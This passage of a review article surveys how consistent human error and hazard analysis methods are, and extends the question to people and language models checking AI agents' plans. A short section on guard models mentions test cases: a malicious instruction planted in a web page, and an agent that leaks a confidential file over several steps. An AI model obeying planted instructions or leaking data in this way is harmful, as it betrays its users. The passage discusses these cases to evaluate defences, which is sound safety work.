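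False alarms raise the estimate instead. If each of the plan's reviewers had also listed five harmless steps, all different, the estimate would be 17 × 15 / 6, or 42.5. The formula is therefore of little use on raw predictions like the engineers', nearly half of which were false. Someone first has to check the predictions and decide which differently worded entries describe the same error.

*A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content* (Briand, El-Emam and colleagues, 2001) tested the approach by comparing its estimates with the known number of defects in eight requirements documents, which had 15 to 29 each. Software professionals at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center had inspected the documents. For each document, Briand and colleagues formed every possible team of two to six inspectors and applied six estimators. Some estimators allowed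 for differences in inspectors' ability, some for differences in how hard the defects were to find, and one for both.

The estimates were generally too low. With fewer than four inspectors, no estimator met their standard of a typical error within 20 percent and no extreme overestimates. A few estimates for three inspectors were far too high, and the worst was 15 times the true number. Two inspectors are therefore too few, although the formula needs only two. El Emam and Laitenberger remarked in *Evaluating capture-recapture models with two inspectors* (2001) that researchers had done little to evaluate the models for teams of two.

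Briand and colleagues recommend the jackknife estimator, which allows for some defects being harder to find than others. Its simplest form starts with the number of defects that a team of k inspectors found and adds (k − 1)/k times the number that only one of them found. The four usability evaluators found 93 problems, about 43 of them reported by only one evaluator. The jackknife therefore estimates a total of 93 + ¾ × 43, or about 125, which would mean they missed about a quarter of the problems. In the NASA data, the jackknife was typically 27 percent too low with three inspectors, but it did much better with four or five.

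Simply asking inspectors to guess what share of the defects they have found may work about as well. Briand and colleagues cite an earlier study in which such guesses had a median error of zero. But they also wanted a more objective measure, because outsiders can't see how an inspector arrives at a guess.

These estimates all assume that reviewers identify errors independently. According to *Twice-Told Critiques* (2026), peer reviews have overlapped more since language models came into use, though the data do not establish that the models caused the increase. *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026) found that, for cancer microbiology papers, language models' lists of limitations resemble one another more than experts' lists do. If two reviewers' lists overlap because they consulted similar models, the formula will give a lower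 estimate of the remaining errors even though the reviewers have missed just as many.

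## Agreement between analysts in related hazard reviews

Researchers have measured agreement more often among usability specialists than among analysts who predict errors. *The evaluator effect*, Hertzum and Jacobsen's review that reported the range of 5 to 65 percent mentioned earlier, covers 11 studies of heuristic evaluation, cognitive walkthrough and thinking-aloud. In a cognitive walkthrough, evaluators go through a task one step at a time and ask whether a new user would know what to do. In a thinking-aloud study, they watch users who describe their thoughts as they work. With all three methods, evaluators of the same interface found markedly different problems. Both novices and experienced evaluators disagreed, even about severe problems in simple systems.

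Of the three methods, the cognitive walkthrough is the most similar to SHERPA, because the evaluator asks fixed questions at every step. Following a step-by-step procedure evidently doesn't ensure that evaluators list the same problems.

Hertzum and Jacobsen considered using kappa, according to MeasuringU's *Assessing Interrater Reliability in UX Research*, but found that it wouldn't work for this kind of data. Kappa requires the number of problems that neither evaluator reported, and nobody knows that number when evaluators can report anything they like. They used "any-two agreement" instead:

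any-two agreement = problems both evaluators found / problems at least one of them found

If one evaluator finds ten problems, another finds eight, and six problems appear on both lists, they found 12 different problems between them. Their agreement is 6/12, or 50 percent. With more than two evaluators, the researcher averages the agreement over all pairs.

The four evaluators who found 93 problems on the same videotapes had an any-two agreement of about 42 percent, assuming again that half of the problems with two or three finders had two. Their agreement was higher for severe problems. *The Evaluator Effect in Usability Tests* (Jacobsen, Hertzum and John, 1998) reports that all four detected 41 percent of the severe problems and that only one evaluator detected another 22 percent, which gives an any-two agreement of about 62 percent. MeasuringU's *Is What You See What You Get?* reports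 an average of about 17 percent when evaluators have little in common except the product.

The TAFEI students' overlap of about 36 percent is well within the range for usability studies, and the calibration analysts' 70 percent is just above it.

### Hospital teams and chemical plants

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) is an engineering method that many hospitals have adopted. A team maps a process, lists how each step could fail, and scores every failure for severity, probability and how easily someone would detect it. *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs* (Shebl, Franklin and Barber, 2012) describes two multidisciplinary teams that each analysed the use of the antibiotics vancomycin and gentamicin. The teams came from two hospitals in the same National Health Service trust and worked in parallel.

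Both teams divided the process into five major steps, such as prescribing the antibiotic and administering it. They still did not reach similar conclusions about the potential failures and their severity, according to the summary by the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ). Sharing an outline of the task was therefore not enough to make the teams' lists match, at least at that level of detail. The lists also differed even though the members of each team had already settled their differences through discussion.

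Only two teams took part, however, and they worked in different hospitals. If pharmacists check every dose in one hospital and only some doses in the other, the two teams should list different failures, and both could be right. To rule this out, researchers would need to have two teams analyse the same ward.

FMEA teams usually multiply the three scores to decide which failures to tackle first, and multiplying magnifies small disagreements. Suppose one team scores a failure 8 for severity, 3 for probability and 5 for detection, and another scores it 7, 4 and 6. The teams differ by one point on each score, but their products are 120 and 168, so the failure could be near the top of one team's list and halfway down the other's.

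Complaints about incomplete analyses in the chemical industry go back at least to the early 1980s. In *On the reliability and validity of safety analysis* (1985), Suokas noted that critics were accusing analysts of overlooking contributors to accidents while some governments were starting to require the analyses. Few people had tested whether the critics were right. Suokas evaluated two methods and, in *Evaluation of the Quality of Safety and Risk Analysis* (1988), proposed that researchers measure reliability, validity and coverage.

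Coverage should be measured separately because some omissions result from the method rather than the analyst. A team doing a HAZOP asks what would happen if, say, the flow in a pipe were too high or too low. The team could do this perfectly and still not consider a maintenance contractor who never received any training. More analysts or better ones would not correct that omission, though a different method might.

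In *Evaluation of the validity of four hazard identification methods with event descriptions*, Suokas and Pyy evaluated HAZOP, FMEA and two other methods using 69 incidents, 51 from seven Finnish process plants and 18 from a data bank. This is a much broader test than one based on a handful of famous disasters. But incidents, like the accidents that researchers have used to test HEI methods, can show only what a method missed, not its false alarms.

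### Methods that cover the whole organisation

Newer methods extend the analysis from the operator to managers, regulators and the information that passes between them. Hulme, Stanton and colleagues (2022) tested three of these in *Testing the reliability and validity of risk assessment methods in Human Factors*. Analysts using Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) model an organisation as a set of controllers and ask how each control action could become unsafe. With the Event Analysis of Systemic Teamwork Broken Links method (EAST-BL), they ask what happens if a connection between tasks or people fails. With the Networked Hazard Analysis and Risk Management System (Net-HARMS), they look for risks in single tasks and then for "emergent" risks, which arise when one task affects another.

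Hulme and colleagues found weak to moderate reliability and validity for all three methods, with no significant differences between them. Analysts identified the most risks with STPA, but it was not significantly more valid than the other two. Because the study measured test-retest reliability, its results show that individual analysts were inconsistent over time, but not how far they agreed with one another.

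Results for Net-HARMS depend heavily on who used it. Dallat, Salmon and Goode introduced the method in *Identifying risks and emergent risks across sociotechnical systems*, where their own predictions covered almost all the risks found in accident data. They later gave the method to two groups of other people in *Testing the validity of the Networked Hazard Analysis and Risk Management System*. Individuals in both groups performed poorly, but pooling each group's analyses improved validity significantly.

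In that second study, the criterion was an analysis by the first two authors, which subject matter experts had reviewed. If a participant found a real risk that the authors had missed, it counted as a false alarm. Dallat and colleagues asked an expert to look at the false alarms, and some may have been credible risks. The validity the study reports is therefore largely agreement between newcomers and the method's developers. This is useful to know, but it does not show how many future accidents either group's list of risks would anticipate.

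In *Using systems thinking-based risk assessment methods to assess hazardous manual tasks*, McCormack, Read and Hulme had four analysts each apply a different method to a hypothetical manual task and compared the results with a benchmark analysis. STPA had the highest hit rate and the second-lowest false alarm rate. But only one analyst used it, so the result could equally be due to that analyst's skill.

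### Accidents that have already happened

Analysts should agree more easily when coding a past accident than when predicting hazards, because they don't have to think of the hazards first. They start with a known outcome, and often with a list of what went wrong, and only have to sort it.

Results from patient safety fit this expectation. In *Toward the translation of systems thinking methods in patient safety practice*, Salmon reports that Net-HARMS had poor validity in forecasting both task risks and emergent risks. Participants in the same research also used AcciMap, which arranges the causes of an accident by level, from equipment and staff up to government. They did well at placing known factors at the right level of the healthcare system and moderately well at identifying the relationships between them. *Evaluation of construct and criterion-referenced validity* compared reports made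 on a near-miss form with interviews and found that people scored well on the form too. Doing well at tasks like these gives little reason to expect good results in forecasting.

Analysts can disagree a good deal even when sorting known factors. In an experiment reported in *Testing the reliability of accident analysis methods* (2023), 30 safety and human factors practitioners analysed the March 2018 collision in which an automated Uber test vehicle killed a pedestrian in Arizona. They used three methods: AcciMap; STAMP-CAST, which looks for failures of control and feedback; and the newer AcciNet, which attaches causes to a network of tasks. They repeated all three analyses four weeks later.

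The researchers gave the practitioners the 37 contributory factors for AcciMap, the 17 for STAMP-CAST and the 35 for AcciNet. With AcciMap, the practitioners placed each factor at one of eight levels and then drew the relationships between factors. With the other two methods, they matched each factor to a control mechanism or a task and classified it.

The score was the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is another name for the phi used in the car radio study:

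phi = (H × CR − FA × M) / √[(H + FA)(H + M)(CR + FA)(CR + M)]

One analysis serves as the predictions and the other as the criterion, so a hit is a choice that appears in both.

| Method | Same analyst, four weeks apart | Two different analysts |
|---|---|---|
| AcciMap | 0.49 | 0.31 |
| AcciNet | 0.48 | 0.34 |
| STAMP-CAST | 0.47 | 0.49 |

All of these fall well short of the 0.8 that the researchers regarded as acceptable. Consistency was lowest for the relationships drawn in AcciMap. The average practitioner repeated only 36 percent of them a month later, and two practitioners typically had 27 percent in common. A safety measure designed to break one of these relationships has a fair chance of targeting one that is missing from a colleague's diagram.

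The abstract calls the participants expert analysts, but their expertise was in their profession rather than in the methods. Of the 30 participants, eight rated their expertise as medium or high in AcciMap, two in STAMP-CAST and none in AcciNet. The results therefore show how experienced safety staff use a method they have just learned. The claim that people agree more once they know a method well remains untested.

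The researchers recommend STAMP-CAST because analysts agreed with each other significantly better when they used it. This advantage is less certain than it looks, partly because the comparison used only ten analysts. The 90 comparisons per method also count each of the 45 pairs twice, once in each direction, and reversing a pair swaps its misses and false alarms but leaves phi unchanged. The pairs overlap too, since each analyst belongs to nine of them. A test that treats the 90 comparisons as independent will therefore overstate the significance of any difference.

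The tasks also differed between the methods. With STAMP-CAST, the practitioners had fewer than half as many factors to place, and they had a finished diagram of the controls to place them on. The researchers think this diagram and the simple classification may explain the better agreement. But someone has to draw such a diagram first, and two people might draw it differently.

An earlier comparison also favoured STAMP-CAST. Goncalves Filho, Jun and Waterson (2019) examined four independent analyses of the sinking of the South Korean ferry *Sewol* and found that analysts using STAMP-CAST shared 65 percent of the causal factors, compared with 38 percent for AcciMap. Igene, Johnson and Long (2022) studied three healthcare teams, which drew 15, 21 and 31 causal links. Even if all 15 links had been among the 31, the any-two agreement between those two teams would have been only 48 percent.

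### Predicting how nuclear crews would perform

Besides listing errors, human reliability analysis (HRA) estimates how likely operators are to fail at a given action. In the International HRA Empirical Study, 14 licensed crews dealt with simulated emergencies at Halden, and 13 teams of analysts predicted the outcomes from descriptions of the scenarios, without knowing how the crews had done. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission lists nine actions in the scenarios where a steam generator tube ruptured and four actions in those where the feedwater supply failed.

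This design avoids most problems of hindsight, and the criterion did not come from the analysts. But nearly every method had only one team, so a bad prediction could be due to either the method or the team. *The U.S. HRA Empirical Study* (Forester, Liao and colleagues, 2016) describes the later American study, which gave each method to several teams for this reason. *Assessment of HRA method predictions against operating crew performance* (2019) covers both studies and compares teams that used the same method.

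The comparison of manual handling methods had only one analyst per method, although repeating each method with several teams seems an obvious step. Repetition takes considerable resources, since a study with five teams for each of four methods needs 20 teams and covers only four methods.

Fourteen crews are also too few to check most of the probabilities. If none of the 14 fails at an action, the true failure rate could be as high as 19 percent. If one crew fails, the usual 95 percent interval runs from about 0.2 to 34 percent, so predictions of 1 percent and 20 percent from two teams would both be consistent with the data. Simulator results are better suited to testing whether analysts can tell which actions are hardest and why.

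Crews also behaved differently in the same scenario with the same indicators. Many HRA methods assume an average operator or crew. An analyst who pictures a cautious crew will predict different errors from one who pictures a hasty crew, and both sets of errors may really occur.

### Checklists in software inspection

None of these studies had a group that reviewed the same material without a method, but software engineers have run that experiment. Before programmers write code, reviewers often check the requirements document, which describes what the software should do, for faults. They usually work from a checklist or "ad hoc", with no particular guidance.

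Adam Porter and Lawrence Votta thought both approaches left reviewers without a systematic way to search. In *An experiment to assess different defect detection methods for software requirements inspections* (1994), they tested an alternative in which each reviewer follows a specific procedure, or scenario. One reviewer might look only for inconsistent data types while another looks for missing functions.

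In *Comparing detection methods for software requirements inspections* (Porter, Votta and Basili, 1995), forty-eight graduate students worked in teams of three, and each team inspected two documents. Some reviewers used scenarios, each aimed at a particular kind of fault. They found more faults than reviewers who used checklists or had no guidance. They were better at finding the kind of fault their scenario targeted and no worse at finding other kinds. Reviewers with checklists did no better than those with no guidance. Meetings didn't increase the number of faults found, because the teams forgot or dropped about as many as they discovered there.

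Students may be poor substitutes for professionals, so Porter and Votta, in *Comparing Detection Methods For Software Requirements Inspections*, repeated the experiment with 18 developers from Lucent Technologies. Scenarios again did better than checklists and ad hoc reading, and checklists again did no better than ad hoc reading.

SHERPA also has a list, but that does not necessarily make it useless. An inspection checklist contains general questions about a whole document, which a reviewer can answer after one quick reading. SHERPA requires an answer for every error mode in each step's class, which makes it closer to a scenario. But all SHERPA analysts have the same instructions, whereas the scenarios deliberately give reviewers different ones.

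This matters for interpreting low agreement. Suppose a document has 30 faults, ten of each of three kinds, and each of three reviewers finds ten. In one team, every reviewer searches for all three kinds and has a one in three chance of finding any given fault. In the other, each reviewer specialises in one kind and finds, on average, eight faults of that kind and one of each other kind.

| | Faults each reviewer finds | Overlap between two reviewers | Faults the team finds |
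|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone searches for everything | 10 | 20% | 21 |
| Each specialises in one kind | 10 | 9% | 25 |

If the reviewers work independently, the specialists agree less than half as much as the other team but find four more faults. A project manager who chose the team with higher agreement would therefore choose the one that finds fewer faults.

### Where the differences come from

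Reviewers of the same system can disagree because they used different methods, divided the task differently or judged the same step differently. They can also appear to disagree because of how their results were counted.

The choice of method can greatly affect the findings. In the *Sewol* comparison, the overlap between AcciMap and STAMP-CAST analyses was as low as 8 percent, compared with 38 and 65 percent between analysts who used the same method. Analysts look for different things when they use the two methods, so it would be unfair to count such differences as their errors. However, a client who commissions one analysis should know that another method could have produced a mostly different report.

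The effect of the task breakdown is harder to measure because most experimenters give every analyst the same finished task analysis, control diagram or list of factors, which probably improves agreement. Nobody has published a direct comparison in which some analysts receive the breakdown and others write their own. Usability research offers a partial substitute. Agreement was about 42 percent when evaluators watched the same videotaped sessions, and about 17 percent when their tasks, users and methods could differ. Hertzum and Jacobsen attribute much of the evaluator effect to vagueness about which tasks to examine, how to carry out the evaluation and what counts as a problem.

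The same analyst can reach different results when repeating a task with the same instructions. Practitioners who used STAMP-CAST agreed with one another about as well as they agreed with their own analyses from a month earlier. If their disagreements came only from stable differences of opinion, each person's two analyses should have been much more alike. With AcciMap, analysts differed more from one another than from their own earlier analyses, so stable differences of opinion probably played some part. The ten analysts who were compared with one another had at least five to ten years of experience and had just had a second round of training, which may have raised their agreement.

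The last step is counting the problems that reviewers have in common, and the way this is done can change the result considerably. Suppose two reviewers list 20 problems each. A strict scorer, who matches only entries that describe the same fault in the same place, finds eight pairs, while a lenient scorer finds 13. For the same lists, any-two agreement is 25 percent (8/32) under strict scoring and 48 percent (13/27) under lenient scoring. Scorers can also reach similar overall percentages while disagreeing about which problems match. When individuals, teams and independent experts matched the same kind of usability problems, they obtained evaluator effects of similar size but disagreed fundamentally about which problems were alike.

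The accident study shows a different effect of scoring. If two analysts choose the same number of items, a hit rate of h between them corresponds to an any-two agreement of h/(2 − h). This conversion can put some of the results on roughly the same scale.

| What the two analysts did | Any-two agreement |
|---|---|
| Looked for usability problems, with little held constant | about 17% |
| Analysed the Uber collision with AcciMap or AcciNet | about 27% |
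| Predicted plausible errors at the vending machine with TAFEI | about 36% |
| Analysed the Uber collision with STAMP-CAST | about 40% |
| Looked for usability problems in the same recorded sessions | about 42% |
| Predicted errors in equipment calibration with PHEA | about 70% |

Coding a past accident produced some of the lowest agreement, although it should have been the easiest of these tasks. This is because analysts had to do more than recognise the same factor to count as agreeing. Two practitioners who both accepted that poor supervision had contributed would count as disagreeing if one assigned it to the company's management and the other to its technical staff. In the other studies, analysts only had to name the same problem. A percentage from one kind of study is therefore a poor benchmark for another, even after conversion to a common scale.

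### Whether low agreement disqualifies a method

Stanton and several of his colleagues hold that a method needs evidence of reliability before people depend on it. *Testing the reliability of accident analysis methods* argues that if the result depends on who did the analysis, an organisation may overlook an effective safety measure or introduce a dangerous one. It adds that pooling the analyses doesn't solve the problem, because "aggregating noise produces more of it". In *Methodological issues in systems Human Factors and Ergonomics*, Salmon likewise gives missing evidence on reliability and validity as one reason the discipline has not had its full impact.

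The objection about noise applies more to a plain union of lists than to a vote. The pooled Net-HARMS analyses were significantly more valid than the individual ones, which should not have happened if the individual lists had been mostly noise.

Others doubt that psychological testing provides the right standard. The accident study itself distinguishes analytical methods, which model how the parts of a system interact, from evaluative methods, which measure something specific. It acknowledges that reliability and validity fit evaluative methods more naturally. On this view, a team that draws an AcciMap is trying to understand an accident, and a second team with a different diagram may have understood another part of it. Baber and Young similarly remark that the expectation of reliability is somewhat alien to ergonomics.

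Heimrich Kanis and Stanton debated the subject in 2014. Kanis had written a paper on the reliability and validity of findings in ergonomics research, and Stanton asked in the title of his commentary where the methodology was in ergonomics methods. The distinction between findings and methods matters here because the 36 students' kappa of 0.18 describes only those students, that vending machine and 12 errors. It becomes a property of TAFEI only if other people get similar figures on other devices, and there are too few studies to establish that. The same caution applies to good results, such as the calibration analysts' 70 percent.

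How much agreement a method needs depends on how people use its output. If a regulator approves or rejects a flight deck on the basis of one analyst's list, another analyst's list should lead to the same decision, and low agreement is a serious defect. A design team that uses a list to start a discussion can tolerate much more variation, because its members will examine each entry before they act on it. Many organisations start by using a list for discussion but gradually come to base decisions on it alone, for instance when a hospital ranks its failures by score and funds fixes for only the top ten.

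The claim that a method helps people to think also needs evidence. Researchers could test it by giving two groups the same task, materials and time, having only one group use the method, and counting the real hazards each group finds. The vending machine experiments came close to this design, but the untrained students had no task chart and received less instruction. The software experiments compared methods on the same documents, and reviewers found more faults when they used scenarios, but not when they used checklists.

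King, Read and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the use of systems thinking methods in healthcare*, trained 67 Australian healthcare workers in AcciMap and Net-HARMS and followed them for six months. They assessed outcomes including the methods' reach, efficacy and adoption. These are reasonable measures for a tool meant to structure discussion, since it only helps if staff keep using it after training. But in 2002 Stanton and Baber distrusted popularity as a ground for judging methods, and staff can like a method that leads them to overlook the same hazards every time.

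## Tests of people and language models as reviewers of AI plans

AI agents are language models that can take actions, such as booking a flight or moving money, and many write a plan before they start. A person or another model can then check whether the steps in the plan are right. SHERPA was designed for a different task, in which the analyst assumes the steps are right and asks how someone could carry them out wrongly. Human Reliability, a consultancy, proposes extending SHERPA to systems that combine people with non-human agents, but the proposal does not include a test.

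No study seems to have compared a person's or a model's SHERPA predictions for an AI agent's plan with what then went wrong. The nearest evidence comes from experiments on how well people and models judge plans, and from the use of models for other kinds of hazard analysis.

### People who read a plan before it runs

In *Plan-Then-Execute*, He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025) asked 248 online participants to complete six everyday tasks with an agent based on GPT-3.5-turbo. The agent wrote a plan for each task and carried it out in a simulation. Some participants could edit the plan, some could approve or correct each action, some could do both and some could do neither.

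The model had made the flaws in the plans without any prompting, but the researchers chose three tasks with flawed plans and three with correct ones, based on their own ratings of every plan from 1 to 5. The worst plan put two currency transactions the user wanted into a single main step. The agent could perform only one action per main step, so it left out one of the transactions. The participants' training had covered this rule.

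At the planning stage, participants said whether they trusted the plan to produce a correct outcome. Among the 127 who could not edit plans, an average of about 13 percent distrusted the flawed plans, and about 13 percent distrusted the correct ones. If distrust counts as predicting a flaw, the hit rate and the false alarm rate are equal:

SI = (0.13 + 1 − 0.13) / 2 = 0.50

As a group, these participants did no better than a reviewer who approves every plan without reading it.

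However, the question was about the outcome, while the researchers rated the plan, and a flawed plan can still work. The figures below are for the 63 participants who left both planning and execution to the agent.

| Task | Researchers' rating of the plan | Participants who distrusted it | Runs that failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange currency | 2 | 11% | 100% |
| Pay a credit card debt | 3 | 21% | 22% |
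| Book a television repair | 3 | 10% | 56% |
| Change an alarm | 5 | 6% | 5% |
| Book flights | 5 | 13% | 2% |
| Plan a trip to Japan | 5 | 19% | 94% |

The credit card plan was flawed but usually worked, so many of the people who trusted it were right about the outcome. The trip plan had the highest rating and nearly always failed, because the agent tended to pick an itinerary that didn't match the request. Nobody could have found that error by reading the plan. The currency plan is the clearest test because it was flawed and failed every time. In this group, 89 percent trusted it.

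The three flawed plans were also for the three tasks that people in a pilot study had considered riskier. Participants who saw more risk in a task tended to trust its plan less, so there was a reason to trust these plans less even without noticing anything wrong. On average, participants trusted the flawed plans no less than the others, which makes it harder to argue that many of them had spotted the flaws.

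### What happened when people edited the plans

Of the 121 participants who could edit the plans, 104 changed at least one. In the currency task, their edits raised the success rate from zero to between 10 and 13 percent, which corresponds to about 14 people. The plan ratings suggest a similar number of repairs. If 10 to 13 percent of participants had turned a plan rated 2 into one rated 5 and the rest had not changed it, the average rating would have risen to the 2.3 or 2.4 that He and colleagues report.

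People also made correct plans worse. When the agent carried out the alarm task without supervision, it succeeded 95 percent of the time with its own plan and 75 percent of the time with edited plans. For a group of 61 editors, that is about 12 fewer successes, compared with about six more in the currency task. Edits lowered the average rating of all three correct plans and did not improve the other two flawed plans.

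Participants did somewhat better at correcting actions than plans. In the Japan task, having participants approve each action raised the success rate from 6 to 23 percent when they couldn't edit the plan. They could then see the wrong itinerary on the screen and compare it with the request.

He et al. conclude that the plans were "convincingly wrong", and one participant mostly left them alone because "they looked fine". This explanation is plausible, but the experiment did not test whether people would have found more flaws in messier plans, since every plan had the same neat, numbered layout. Participants with more experience of language models trusted the agent more, but their trust in the plans was no better calibrated.

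The stakes were also low. Participants received a bonus of five pence for each high-quality plan and each correct result, and they exchanged no real money in the currency task. Someone about to exchange 10,000 euros might read more carefully. But people who use an agent every day may read its plans less carefully than volunteers who know they are being studied.

### Questions that make people think about a plan

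If people accept plans because the plans look plausible, a question about the plan might make them look more closely. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested this in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, with 214 participants and five writing tasks, such as summarising a news article. GPT-4o produced a plan and a draft for each task. The researchers had it put one error in each of three plans: a wrong step, a missing step, or unnecessary steps. They then inspected the output themselves.

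Participants saw the plan together with the finished draft, which contained any error from the plan. They could therefore find the error by reading the draft, which someone reviewing a plan in advance can't do. The researchers coded whether each person's written feedback identified the planted error or correctly found none. This is a stricter test than asking whether someone trusts a plan.

Before giving feedback, one group had to choose a step and state the assumption behind it. Another group chose the most critical step and considered what would happen if it failed or changed. A third group answered both questions, and a control group just clicked a button.

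The group that looked for assumptions made the most accurate judgements and accepted the fewest faulty plans. The what-if group did worst on both measures. These two groups differed significantly from each other but not from the control group. The reported effect size for accepting faulty plans, 0.19, corresponds to a difference of at most 19 percentage points.

Only the what-if question resembles SHERPA, because it asks about the consequences of a failed step. It may have done badly because it presupposes that the step is appropriate. A person who imagines "group the reviews by theme" going wrong thinks about how the agent might carry out that step, and may not ask whether grouping by theme suits the request. Looking for an assumption raises that issue more directly.

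The comparison was not quite even, though, because the answer options for the assumptions question could have helped participants notice errors. GPT-4o wrote these options, which described what the model might have assumed at each step. The what-if questions came from a fixed template that contained no such clues.

Ghosh and colleagues also report an adjusted analysis that appears to contradict the simple comparison. After adjustment for differences between participants and tasks, the assumptions group had less than half the control group's odds of making an accurate judgement. The order of all four groups is reversed, and the tasks with planted errors, which had lower accuracy in the simple comparison, appear easier. Most likely, the adjusted analysis modelled the odds of a wrong judgement instead of a right one. If so, the assumptions question did improve accuracy compared with no question.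 But the paper describes the result as a reduction in accuracy, so the benefit remains uncertain.

Participants thought the what-if question was more helpful, even though it produced the worst judgements, which supports Stanton and Baber's distrust of users' opinions.

### Errors that people overlook while an agent works

Some studies have looked at what people notice once an agent is running. In *When Should Users Check?* (2025), participants usually checked whether the final screenshot matched what they wanted, and searched the history only if it didn't. Some overlooked the agent's original mistake because the agent kept working and they expected it to correct itself later. In *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents* (2025), 14 of 31 participants encountered at least one operational error. Many who used Operator, an agent that controls a computer, did not notice the errors and blamed the website,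 their security settings or themselves for the lack of progress.

The errors in both studies occurred naturally, but they were errors of execution, so the studies do not show how often people would find a bad step in a plan. They do suggest that a reviewer who misses a bad step can't count on noticing it later.

One participant in the study by He and colleagues wanted to plan, test, observe and then return to the plan. *Plans Work in Mysterious Ways* (2026) describes a spreadsheet agent design that allows something similar. The agent asks about anything unclear, and the user edits the plan and can then run part of it and inspect the result. Running part of the plan would help with errors like the wrong itinerary, which appear only when the agent acts. It is less useful when the first few steps include an action that nobody can undo, such as a payment.

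### Language models that check steps before they run

An early test of models as plan reviewers had an unusually clear criterion. Valmeekam, Marquez and Kambhampati (2023), in *Can Large Language Models Really Improve by Self-critiquing Their Own Plans?*, had GPT-4 write plans for rearranging stacks of blocks and then judge whether they were valid. A conventional program checked the same plans, so nobody's opinion entered into the scoring. The errors were natural. Of 45 invalid plans, GPT-4 rejected seven, and it wrongly rejected one of 55 valid plans. Its SI was therefore

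(7/45 + 1 − 1/55) / 2 = 0.57

GPT-4 rarely raised a false alarm because it rarely objected to anything. This result is dated, since GPT-4 came out in March 2023 and current models are far more capable. The test is worth repeating with them because a program can determine whether each plan works.

More recent work mostly concerns guard models, which judge an action before an agent performs it. The guard in *OSGuard* (2026) receives the user's instruction, the current state of the computer and the proposed action. It then allows the action or blocks it as either unrelated to the task or unsafe. If it blocks the action, it explains why, and the agent proposes another from the same state.

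*StepGuard* (2026) requires a more detailed diagnosis. The guard judges whether the situation is safe, whether it contains a source of risk and of what type, and, optionally, which step is unsafe. A situation can contain a source of risk and still be safe. For example, an agent may open a web page that contains a malicious instruction, recognise the instruction and ignore it. A guard that objected to every source of risk would raise a false alarm in this case.

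These guards have more information than the reviewer of a complete plan because they have the results of every earlier step. For example, the plan "find the record and email the customer" looks harmless, but if the search returns the wrong customer's record, the guard can stop the agent from emailing that customer.

A guard can also intervene too late to prevent harm. *DreamGuard* (2026) measures both the share of unsafe runs in which a guard intervenes and the share in which it first intervenes before the first hazardous step. Suppose a guard intervenes in 80 of 100 unsafe runs, including 50 in which it does so before the hazardous step, and in 10 of 100 safe runs. Its SI is 0.85 if every intervention in an unsafe run counts as a hit, but 0.70 if late ones count as misses. The lower figure is the relevant one when the hazardous step is a payment or a file deletion.

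One of the test sets in *DreamGuard* contains runs in which risk builds up over several steps before the agent violates a safety rule. An agent might read a confidential file, summarise it, and later post the summary in a public channel. A reviewer who considers each step separately could approve all three. SHERPA's error modes also apply to one step at a time, so a similar checklist for plans would need a way to consider combinations of steps.

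The bad steps in these tests are partly artificial. *OSGuard* uses prepared actions as well as full tasks with added risks, and one *DreamGuard* test set contains attacks on agents. For *DreamGuard*, a language model labelled the hazards using rules for each test set, and two people then reviewed the labels independently. Human review makes the labels more trustworthy, but people who start from a model's labels may miss some of the hazards it missed. If a guard finds one of those hazards, the test counts the finding as an error.

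No study here gave the same plans to people and to models. GPT-4 was scored on block puzzles and online volunteers on household tasks, so their scores don't show whether people or models find more bad steps.

### Language models that carry out hazard analysis

Several researchers have asked models to do the work of the analysts described earlier. In *Can large language models automate the HAZOP process without human intervention?*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, a LLAMA model and a Gemini model the same prompt and diagram of pipes and instruments. They compared the resulting worksheets with one that experts had prepared.

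All four models scored above 86 percent for similarity to the experts' worksheet, but only 19 to 37 percent of their scenarios were valid in meaning. Similarity can be high even when few scenarios are valid, because worksheets about the same plant share most of their vocabulary. For example, "valve fails open, pressure rises" and "valve fails open, pressure falls" differ by one word, but at most one of them can be right for a given part of the plant.

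The Gemini model generated the most scenarios, an average of 34.3 per worksheet. If its share of valid scenarios was within the reported range, about 7 to 13 of them were valid, and a safety engineer would have to find those among more than 20 others. Its share of false predictions would then be larger than the SHERPA engineers' 47 percent, though the criterion was different. The safeguards the models suggested also relied heavily on procedures, which work only if people follow them.

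The work closest to human error identification is *From Checklists to Chatbots*, which examined language models for human reliability analysis in nuclear power. Expert reviewers found that the models mixed up concepts from different methods, left out formal task analysis steps that the chosen method requires, and identified human failure events poorly. These flaws are serious because later stages of the analysis depend on the task analysis and the list of failures. *KRAIL* (2024) uses a language model for a narrower purpose in the same field, estimating the basic probability that a person will fail at a given task.

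Kaya, Bovell and Sujan (2025), in *Large language models powered system safety assessment*, had ChatGPT and Gemini carry out STPA without help. The researchers also tried the Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM), which examines how ordinary variation in one activity affects others. ChatGPT generally did better, but both models failed to build on their earlier answers or treat the system as a whole. Each stage of STPA uses the results of the one before, so a model that loses track of the hazards it has listed will produce unsafe control actions that don't correspond to them.

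Models did better in an earlier study where people stayed involved. In *Safety Analysis in the Era of Large Language Models* (2023), ChatGPT, when used only once, missed some of the unsafe control actions that human analysts had found but suggested new ones. With repeated exchanges, it produced everything on the human list and more. However, a longer list will often include a shorter one, and this comparison does not show how many of the additions were useful. The best arrangement also required the most skill from the safety experts, who therefore contributed to its result. *Can Large Language Models assist in Hazard Analysis?*, by Diemert and Weber (2023), had also proposed that the model work with the analyst rather than replace them.

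Research on security risks suggests that performance depends on the kind of model. In *Leveraging Large Language Models for Preliminary Security Risk Analysis* (2024), human experts outperformed a general model, but a version trained further on relevant examples outperformed six of the seven experts. *Beyond Words* (2024) found that models identified a larger share of the risks, while experts were more accurate overall. Similarly, on the vending machine, SHERPA identified a larger share of the errors, while TAFEI was more accurate overall.

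*Benchmarking Large Language Models on Safety Risks in Scientific Labs* presents a larger test, on safety in laboratories, where a scientist might ask a model for a procedure and then follow it. The test includes 765 multiple-choice questions and 404 realistic scenarios, and covers identifying hazards and predicting consequences. The paper concludes that models are still far from reliable enough for safe laboratory work.

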